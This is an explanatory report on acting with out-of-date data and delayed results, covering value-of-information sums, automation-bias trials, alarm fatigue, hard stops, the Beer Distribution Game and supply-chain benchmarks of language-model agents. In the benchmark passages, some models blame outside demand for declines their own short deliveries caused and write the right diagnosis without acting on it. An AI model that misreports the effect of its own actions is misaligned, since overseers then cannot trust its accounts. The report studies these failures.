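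Howard's example shows that the value of checking an uncertain input can be out of proportion to the size of the uncertainty. A company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or its rivals' lowest bid. With Howard's figures scaled up to round numbers, the cost could be anything from $0 to $96,000 and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $192,000, with all values equally likely. The best bid earns an average profit of $27,000. Knowing the cost before bidding would add $1,000 to that average, while knowing the lowest rival bid would add $27,000.

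The range for the rival bid is only twice as wide, but knowing that bid lets the company decide whether it wins the contract. Knowing both figures would add $29,000, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. A leader with several doubtful inputs may therefore undervalue a pair of checks by judging each one alone.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

The case for checking is stronger when one outcome is permanent. The table uses the earlier assumption that a crew stranded under fire is as bad as a 300-minute trip.

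| Age of the report on arrival | Value of a check if a broken bridge costs only time | Value if a stranded crew would come under fire |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 12.4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.8 minutes | 22.6 minutes |
| 3 hours | 10.4 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
| 6 hours | 13.7 minutes | 13.7 minutes |

At one hour, the danger makes the check about six times as valuable, although the bridge is no more likely to fall. At six hours, the danger does not change the check's value, because a leader who could not check would avoid the bridge either way.

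Deaths are hard to convert into minutes, but the leader can still compare the time spent checking with the harm it prevents. Suppose one record in 1,000 on a target list labels a school as a military building. Finding it takes analysts about 167 hours, the same as the Minab check. Few people would call that too much time to spend protecting a school full of children, even though 999 of the checks would find nothing.

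Waiting also keeps both options open, because a command that leaves a building off today's list can add it tomorrow but cannot undo a strike.

### Between yes and no

A leader who considers only whether to accept or reject the recommendation may overlook better plans. Suppose the report will be three hours old and a scout needs ten minutes to reach a viewpoint over the bridge. The convoy could wait for the scout, or leave at once and turn back if the news is bad.

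| Plan | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Take the long route | 45.0 minutes |
| Wait ten minutes for the scout, then choose | 37.8 minutes |
| Take the short route without checking | 36.8 minutes |
| Leave now by the short route, and turn back if the scout reports the bridge down | 31.9 minutes |

The last plan works best because its first step can be reversed. A convoy that turns round after ten minutes reaches the clinic in 65 minutes, rather than the 85 it would take if it drove all the way to the broken bridge first.

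This plan needs an abort condition, a rule set before departure for when to stop. The rule should also cover silence, because the scout's radio may fail. If a broken bridge would only delay the crew, they should carry on after ten minutes of silence, because turning back is better only when the bridge has less than a 31% chance of standing. If a stranded crew would come under fire, that threshold rises to 84%, and they should turn back.

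A narrower action can also help. The ambulance could take the long route while lorries carrying blankets try the bridge, or a command could go ahead with a list of targets but leave out the one building in doubt.

Waiting should have a deadline, set by the moment when a good option disappears. If the patient must arrive within 60 minutes, the long route remains safe for 15 more minutes. The leader can wait that long for news of the bridge and then has to leave by the long route, whatever news has arrived.

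Some first steps are harder to reverse than they look. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests four questions to ask before acting on an AI warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can it be reversed if later information changes the assessment?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow later options before anyone understands the warning well enough?

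Moving troops as a precaution may fail this test. The troops can return home, but the opponent may already have taken the move as preparation for an attack and responded. The analysts would then be interpreting a situation that their own side had changed. An internal alert carries much less of this risk. The commentary offers historical examples but no measurements, though its questions also apply outside war. For instance, a hospital can call in an operating team and still send it home, but it is harder to reverse course once the surgeon has made the first cut.

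### The case for acting on old data

Delay can kill people, just as a wrong decision can, and the decision to wait is itself based on old data. For example, a doctor who holds back treatment until the latest blood result arrives is relying on an earlier impression that the patient can wait.

The situation can also change during the check. With a three-hour-old report, waiting ten minutes for the scout is about a minute slower than leaving without a check, once the calculation allows for the bridge falling after the scout looks. Without that allowance, the wait would seem worthwhile, because a perfect check saves 10.4 minutes.

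If conditions change fast enough, no check before departure helps. Suppose bridges fell at a rate of two an hour. A bridge standing when the convoy left would have only a 51% chance of still standing 20 minutes later, so even confirming that it was standing at departure would not justify the short route.

In air defence, the attacker determines how much time the defenders have. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a US Naval Postgraduate School project, divided the time before an incoming missile arrives among the steps needed to stop it. Its simulated scenarios range from human decisions under low stress to full automation under high stress. A crew with seconds left cannot ask for a fresh satellite image, so its commander has to decide beforehand which inputs are good enough to fire on.

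Acting on old data is right when no available check could change the choice, when the result would arrive too late or be out of date before it could be used, or when waiting for it would do more harm than the check is expected to prevent. Acting on old data is also easier to defend when the action can be reversed.

The argument against waiting is much weaker for a fixed target. A mobile launcher may leave within the hour, but a building will probably still be there tomorrow. Commanders can reply that waiting would lose the surprise of a war's first day, which is a good reason to keep the start time but not to keep every building on the target list.

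### How people treat a machine's advice

All of this depends on the leader weighing the doubtful input calmly, which *automation bias* can make harder. This is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite conflicting evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial of this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three cases.

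*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that doctors given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the loss came from the three flawed cases, scores fell by about 28 points on each. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI training, so the training may still have helped.

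*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that found a larger effect after readers had come to trust the system. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Someone who plants false inputs could exploit the same pattern by sending accurate reports first.

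Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in a real-world trial had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious error, because the researchers did not plant any.

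Most randomised trials of this kind of support have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. We can therefore be more confident that the bias exists than about its size in live work, where a doctor can examine the patient and ask another question.

### What time pressure changes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a countdown by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a prediction from a working AI system. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

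The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a laboratory may need to know only whether a sample is above 25%, the level required for direct DNA sequencing. On that question, experts switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), and from a wrong judgement to the AI's correct one in only 29. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

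There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The sample is small, but the result suggests that counting how often people follow bad advice can miss part of the harm done by haste.

Experts with more experience relied less on the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found less automation bias among more advanced trainees in breast imaging, although it tested only 20 of them. But experience did not protect Dratsch's senior radiologists very well, so a command should not treat a senior officer's approval as a substitute for fresh data.

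### Whether a warning changes the decision

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) also tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of the advice on each case, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

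The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, so displaying uncertainty can change decisions. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure.

The method would probably not work for the convoy. Other models can spot a mistake in medical reasoning, but three models that read the same outdated report on the bridge would all show green.

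None of these experiments displayed the age of the data, so we can only infer that doing so would help. Doctors responded to a signal about the case in front of them, which suggests that a display should show both the age of the data and how it affects the decision at hand. The convoy's screen could show "Seen 11:40, 66% chance of standing when you arrive, a check is worth up to 14 minutes".

Longer explanations are a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that explaining an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. A link to the original sighting may therefore help more than a paragraph about why the system treats it as reliable.

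### When most records carry a warning

People who see many false or unimportant alarms begin to ignore them all, as when pilots silence ground-proximity alarms after false satellite signals. This is known as *alarm fatigue*.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 records, five of which are dangerously wrong. A rule that flags every record more than a year old flags 800, including all five, so only one warning in 160 points to a real danger. An officer who dismisses 50 warnings at random has a 72% chance of missing none of the five dangerous records, and will reasonably conclude that dismissing warnings is safe. Checking all 800 records at ten minutes each would take 133 hours.

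A better rule, based on the value of information, flags a record only if its contents could plausibly have changed and the change would alter the decision. It would flag an old entry for a building's use, especially near homes, but not an equally old entry for its location. If the rule flags 40 records and catches four of the five errors, one warning in ten identifies a real error and the checks take less than seven hours.

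The shorter list also misses one error that the cruder rule flagged. It is still an improvement if people would have checked fewer than 640 of the cruder rule's 800 warnings, chosen at random, because it then finds more errors. A command with enough staff to check all 800 should do so before irreversible actions.

### Advisory warnings and hard stops

An advisory warning lets the user continue, often with one click, while a *hard stop* blocks the action until a named person releases it. The alerts that commanders reportedly set aside before the Minab strike were advisory in practice.

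The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that helps to explain the difference, in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Heeding an advisory warning takes effort that people can easily avoid by ignoring it, whereas a hard stop makes skipping the check take effort. The report also notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, which gives some support for requiring a name.

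Hard stops fail if they are too common. If each release takes five minutes, 800 releases take an officer about 67 hours. Under that pressure, the officer will start to approve them in batches, and the hard stop will have no more effect than an advisory warning, even though the officer still signs each release. Forty releases take three hours and 20 minutes, which one person can do properly in a day.

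Hard stops can block an action that should not wait. An ambulance crew that needs permission to use an hour-old report may lose more time getting permission than it could lose by relying on the report, and an air-defence crew may have no time to ask. Advisory warnings are better when delay is dangerous or the action is easy to reverse. Hard stops suit actions that are irreversible and can wait, such as a planned strike on a fixed building.

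Someone should settle these categories before decisions become urgent. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision support system. It also warns that organisations may rely too much on such systems in extreme situations, when they are willing to take more risks. A rule written in advance should also name a deputy who can lift a hard stop when the person in charge of it is unavailable, because otherwise people will learn to work around it.

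The person who releases the action should record what evidence they saw and when it was observed. The release then needs its own expiry time. If an officer clears the short route based on the 11:40 sighting, that clearance should lapse at 16:31, when the sighting reaches its age limit.

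## Acting and learning when results arrive late

After acting on a recommendation, people may wait minutes or months to learn the result. The convoy finds out during the drive whether the bridge is standing, while a hospital that sends patients home earlier may need three months to learn whether they stayed well. Long delays lead people to over-correct, because they repeat an action before seeing its effect, and to keep following bad advice, because they don't yet have the results that would show it is bad.

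### A bed shortage seen two days late

In an invented example, a hospital is suddenly short of 100 beds. Each morning its software recommends how many to open, and staff have them ready by the next morning. The recommended number is a fraction *k* of the shortage as it stood *d* days earlier. If the hospital has spare beds, the same rule closes some of them.

gap tomorrow = gap today − *k* × (gap *d* days ago)

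Suppose *k* is 0.8 and the figure is two days old. A shortage of 100 beds begins on day 0, so the software first reads it on day 2 and recommends opening 80 beds. The figure is still 100 on days 3 and 4, and the software recommends another 80 beds each day. The hospital opens 240 beds for a shortage of 100.

| Day | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 0.3 | *k* = 0.8, counting beds already ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
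| 0 | 100 short | 100 short | 100 short |
| 3 | 20 short | 70 short | 20 short |
| 6 | 156 spare | 11 spare | 0 |
| 10 | 215 short | 16 spare | 0 |
| 15 | 320 spare | 6 short | 0 |
| 20 | 455 short | 1 spare | 0 |

The swings in the second column grow without limit, although nothing has happened to the hospital since day 0. With a current figure, the same rule would have cut the gap to 20 beds in one day and to 4 the next.

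The gap dies away only if *k* is above zero and below 2cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)).

| Age of the figure | *k* must be below |
|---|---|
| Current | 2 |
| 1 day | 1 |
| 2 days | 0.62 |
| 3 days | 0.45 |
| 30 days | 0.05 |

The limit can be derived by assuming that the gap is multiplied by the same number *z* every day. Putting this into the rule gives *z*^(*d*+1) − *z*^*d* + *k* = 0. The gap shrinks to zero if every solution, including the complex ones that produce swings, has a size below 1. As *k* rises from zero, the first solutions to reach size 1 do so when *k* equals the limit. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, proves a more general version and credits the original result to earlier mathematicians.

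At the limit, a full swing lasts 4*d* + 2 days, which is ten days for a two-day delay. So, as a rough test, if shortages return at intervals of about four or five times the reporting delay, the hospital may be causing them itself.

Software that adjusts itself from late results has the same problem. *Mixed-gradients Distributed Filtered Reference Least Mean Square Algorithm* (2025) derives an equivalent limit for a noise-cancelling system whose updates arrive late. For models that learn from delayed feedback, *IGT-OMD* (2026) uses a simpler, stricter condition that amounts to keeping *k* at or below 1/(2*d*).

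### Three remedies and a misjudged delay

The simplest remedy is to take smaller steps. With *k* at 0.3, the hospital never has more than 26 spare beds, and the swings shrink, but patients wait longer. With *k* at 0.14, the hospital never overshoots but is 16 beds short on day 10.

Even small steps can be too large if someone underestimates the delay. A *k* of 0.5 is safe when the figure is two days old, but the swings grow if it is really three days old. The cautious condition gives a *k* of 0.25 for a two-day delay, which would still be safe if the delay were five days.

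The hospital can keep its large steps if the software subtracts beds that staff have ordered but that the figure does not yet include. On day 3 the figure is still 100, but the software has a record of the 80 beds ordered the day before, so it treats the gap as 20 and orders 16.

This remedy fails when an order drops off the list too early. Suppose the figure is three days old, and the software subtracts only the last two days' orders. On day 6 it stops counting the original 80 beds, which don't appear in the figure until day 7, so it orders another 65. The next day the hospital has 64 spare beds, and the swings slowly grow from there. A safer design keeps each order on the list until someone confirms that the figure includes it.

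Counting orders accounts only for the hospital's own actions. If new admissions add 10 beds a day to the shortage, the software should also estimate the current shortage by adding 20 to a two-day-old figure. If the figure is actually three days old, this estimate is 10 beds too low. If admissions have already peaked, the software may order beds that nobody needs.

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes a stock-ordering rule of this kind designed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule estimates how much usable stock will be left just before the new order arrives, then orders enough to reach a target, up to a cap. It orders more when the estimate is less certain. This version assumes a known delivery time, so if a delivery were late, the rule would estimate stock for the wrong day.

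### People in the Beer Distribution Game

People make the same mistake as the hospital's software. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989) analysed a game in which four players run a beer supply chain. The retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Beer takes about four weeks to arrive. Players pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and $1 a week for each case they owe a customer.

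In the game Sterman studied, customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 onwards. Among 44 players in 11 games, this change set off swings that lasted an average of 21 weeks. The factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and the teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Sterman kept only games with accurate records, which slightly favoured the better players.

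He then estimated how much of the beer already on order each player took into account. The average was 34%, and only five players counted more than two-thirds. One factory manager ignored it all and tried to correct about 65% of the gap each week. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, although its customer never ordered more than 20. In another game, a factory manager counted all the beer on order and corrected 35% of the gap. The customer's orders reached 50 cases a week, but the factory's orders varied less than the customer's.

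After the game, most players guessed that customer demand had risen and then fallen. They blamed customers for swings the players had caused themselves, and thought better forecasts would help. But in the experiments reported in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006), swings persisted even when every player knew the distribution of customer demand.

In an earlier experiment that Sterman summarises, each player made investment decisions alone for a simulated economy, with perfect information and no time limit. These players also underestimated delays and overlooked actions that had yet to take effect, so limited information and time pressure do not fully explain the same errors in the later game.

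Sterman doubts that real managers forget their own orders. He suggests that the problem in real markets is that firms cannot see what their competitors have on order. Two hospitals responding separately to the same regional shortage could each fail to account for the other's orders, even if both kept perfect records of their own.

### Language models in the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. In the best set-up, the models' costs were up to 80% lower than student teams' costs. Even without special settings, a small Qwen model cut costs by 77% and GPT-5 mini by 33%.

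Individual runs varied widely around those averages. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its highest was 8,644. Orders differed from run to run even when customers bought four cases every week, so the variation came from the models.

Taking the most common answer from 10 or 100 attempts did not steady the orders. Long and colleagues conclude that repetition did not help because the models lacked a sound ordering rule. A budget that capped each order cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. Further training on simulated games worked better for Qwen, reducing its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353.

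Giving the models extra information about stock on its way helped little and often made the swings worse. Displaying earlier orders is therefore a weaker remedy than having ordinary software subtract them from the gap before the model is given it.

Newer models still have trouble when the consequences are less direct. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) tested 16 models as the buyer for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. If the buyer delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in later weeks. The buyer can prevent this by switching on a service that covers shortfalls with expensive local purchases.

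Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while a scripted version of expert practice made $10,795.

The researchers examined 323 of the 90-day runs in which short deliveries reduced later orders. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the decline. It also protected every customer within three days of writing this in only 12 runs (3.7%). On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand, as Sterman's players had, and it did not switch on protection until day 71.

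The 3.7% figure understates how well the models did because it leaves out protection that a model set up in the first two days. GPT-6 Astra already covered 93.5% of customers' product lines by day 14 and had little left to change. But the gap between diagnosis and action also appeared in stocking decisions. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. Oro AI, the company behind the study, built the benchmark and chose tasks in which ignoring delayed effects hurt results, so ignoring them may do less harm in ordinary buying.

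### 3,600 decisions before the first result

People over-correct when they react too strongly to late results, but a longer delay may leave them with no results to react to. Suppose the hospital's software now advises on 40 discharges a day, and an outcome is bad if the patient dies or returns to hospital within 90 days. The hospital will make 40 × 90 = 3,600 decisions before the first day's results are complete.

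The hospital can't learn much from those first 40 results. If 10% of patients normally have a bad outcome and the advice raises this to 15%, the hospital should expect six bad outcomes instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. It needs about 320 results, or eight days' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with an ordinary 5% significance test. It will have them all on day 98.

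| How the hospital uses the advice | Decisions before it can judge | Extra bad outcomes if the advice is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 40 patients a day throughout | 3,920 | 196 |
| 10 patients a day | 1,220 | 61 |
| 40 a day for eight days, then a pause until day 98 | 320 | 16 |

Using the advice for 10 patients a day delays the verdict until day 122. The pause leads to the same verdict on the same day as full use, with far fewer people exposed.

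A pause can also harm patients. If the advice cut bad outcomes from 10% to 5%, about 180 more patients would have a bad outcome during a 90-day pause. Pausing makes most sense when the earlier evidence is weak or the possible harm is permanent. With strong evidence from similar hospitals, a gradual increase is easier to defend.

### When an early indicator helps

The hospital could look for a sign that arrives sooner, such as a return to the emergency department within three days. Suppose 5% of patients who will do well come back that early. The sign's value then depends on how common early returns are among patients who will do badly.

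| Early returns among patients with a bad outcome | Results needed to detect the harm | Day of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 1,040 | 29 |
| 20% | About 8,700 | 222 |

The stronger indicator gives a warning more than two months before the 90-day results. The weaker one takes longer to give a warning than the outcome itself takes to arrive, because most early returns are unrelated to the harm.

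Even a strong indicator misleads if the advice changes what it measures. For example, if the software recommends telling patients to come back at the first sign of trouble, early returns will rise even though serious outcomes may fall.

Incomplete results can mislead too. Suppose bad outcomes occur evenly over the 90 days. Thirty days after discharge, only a third of them have happened, so the rate under the harmful advice is 5%. If a dashboard counts everyone else as a success, the advice appears to halve the usual 10% rate. The fair comparison is with earlier patients' 30-day rate, which was 3.3%.

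The wholesale simulation has two examples of misleading early results. In one run, a customer placed a normal order for onions after a short delivery. The model, an untrained Qwen, took this as a reason to switch off protection, and did so 31 times in two days. The lost business cost an estimated $4,177. In other runs, a trained version of the model kept customers supplied by making emergency purchases at about two and a half times the wholesale price. Service looked good while cash ran down, and in 5 of 12 runs the model could not pay for some of these purchases.

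The hospital can also watch for changes in the software's advice. If the share of patients the software recommends sending home jumps from 60% to 75% in a week, somebody should find out why that day. The cause may be a broken input or just a different mix of patients, so such a change is a reason to investigate, but monitoring the advice cannot replace data on patient outcomes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

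Some results never arrive. If a hospital keeps a patient in, it will not learn whether that patient would have been safe at home. Its records can show which discharges were unsafe but not which stays were unnecessary, so advice that is far too cautious may look very safe.

A shop's sales records understate demand when its shelves run empty. If 100 customers want broccoli and the shop stocks 60, its records show 60 sales. A buyer who treats sales as demand will order 60 again. Bansal and colleagues compared a subset of nine models with a fixed rule that corrected its sales figures for hours when shelves were empty. Every model in the subset bought 5 to 42% less produce than the rule.

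Sometimes it is easy to observe the option that nobody chose. For example, a scout can check the bridge after the convoy has taken the long route. When the hospital can't observe the option it didn't choose, it can choose at random in some cases where doctors consider both options acceptable, and then compare the results. It should not do this with patients for whom one option is clearly dangerous.

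Even an accidental comparison can help. In one run of the wholesale simulation, Google's Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2 and left four unprotected. By day 10 the unprotected customers had roughly halved their orders, while the protected ones had not. The model then protected all six. The customers might have differed in other ways, but the comparison was much better evidence than total sales could have been.

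### Advice that changes its own result

A correct forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose the software estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of returning to hospital. Nurses visit them, and only 15% return. Someone who compared only these two figures would conclude that the software had estimated twice the true risk, although the visits it prompted may have kept 150 people out of hospital.

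Retraining on those results could undo the benefit. The new version estimates such patients' risk at 15% and drops them from the list for visits. Without visits, their risk returns to 30%, but the hospital learns this only after another 90 days. This delay causes the same kind of swing as in the bed shortage.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If doctors withdraw treatment because the software predicts that a patient will die, the patient's death makes the forecast look accurate.

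The hospital therefore needs to record what staff did after each forecast. It can then check the software's accuracy among patients who received ordinary care, provided that staff did not choose those patients for ordinary care because they looked healthier. When there are too few nurses to visit everyone in a group, the hospital can test whether the visits work by offering them to a randomly chosen half.

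### Trust without results

Staff have to decide how far to trust the software long before the hospital has enough results to know how accurate it is. Distinguishing an adviser that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time takes about 86 results, using the same test as before. A short run of successes is weak evidence of accuracy, since an adviser with 80% accuracy gets ten in a row right about 11% of the time. Yet ten correct suggestions were enough to lead the radiologists in the mammogram experiment to trust the ones that followed.

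Without results, people tend to judge advice by whether it sounds right. Pfaff warns that users' trust in a generated plan depends almost entirely on how well it matches their experience, which can reinforce existing biases. He also points out that a plan can succeed even though it is based on a spurious correlation.

Agreement with the user is a poor measure of software's accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. Software that is right in 90%, and makes its mistakes independently of the doctor's, will agree with the doctor 74% of the time. Software that repeats the doctor's opinion will agree every time but be right in only 80% of cases, so a doctor who ranks the two by agreement will choose the less accurate one.

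Old cases with known outcomes give faster feedback. The hospital can mix some in with current cases, hide the outcomes, and tell staff afterwards how they and the software did. The old cases should date from after the model's training cutoff, because the outcomes of earlier ones may be in its training data. If patients or treatments have changed since then, results on old cases cannot show how the software will do now.

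Most of the experiments on automation bias described earlier lasted a session or two. They don't show whether people's trust in an AI adviser becomes more accurate over months of slow feedback or just becomes a habit.

### What to record and when to stop

The hospital can prepare for late results before it follows the first recommendation:

1. **Write the forecast so that someone can check it.** "Low risk" is too vague. "8% chance of death or return to hospital by 12 March" has a probability and a date. A single outcome cannot prove it wrong, but among 100 such patients there should be about eight bad outcomes.
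2. **Save what the software used.** The record needs each input with its observation time, the objective, the software version, the recommendation, and what staff actually did. People who know the outcome will otherwise remember the evidence as clearer than it was.
3. **Set the review date by the number of complete results.** In this example it is day 98. Until then, the record should list an unfinished case as "not yet known".
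4. **Choose the stopping rule in advance.** With 320 results and a normal rate of 10%, the hospital expects 32 bad outcomes. It could stop using the advice at 43, which chance alone would produce only about 2.5% of the time. Obvious serious harm should stop it sooner.
5. **Limit exposure until the review.** After 320 patients, staff return to their usual practice or continue with a small number of cases. They extend the advice to more patients only when the results justify it.
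6. **Name the person who will act on the result.** The models in the wholesale simulation often wrote down the right problem and carried on buying as before. A review can end the same way if nobody has the authority to switch the software off.
7. **Rerun the saved cases whenever the software changes.** If the supplier updates it every month, 90-day results will always describe a version that the hospital no longer uses. If the new version gives the same advice in 318 of the 320 cases, the old results are still useful. If it changes 60 of them, the hospital should treat it as a new adviser and start the count again.
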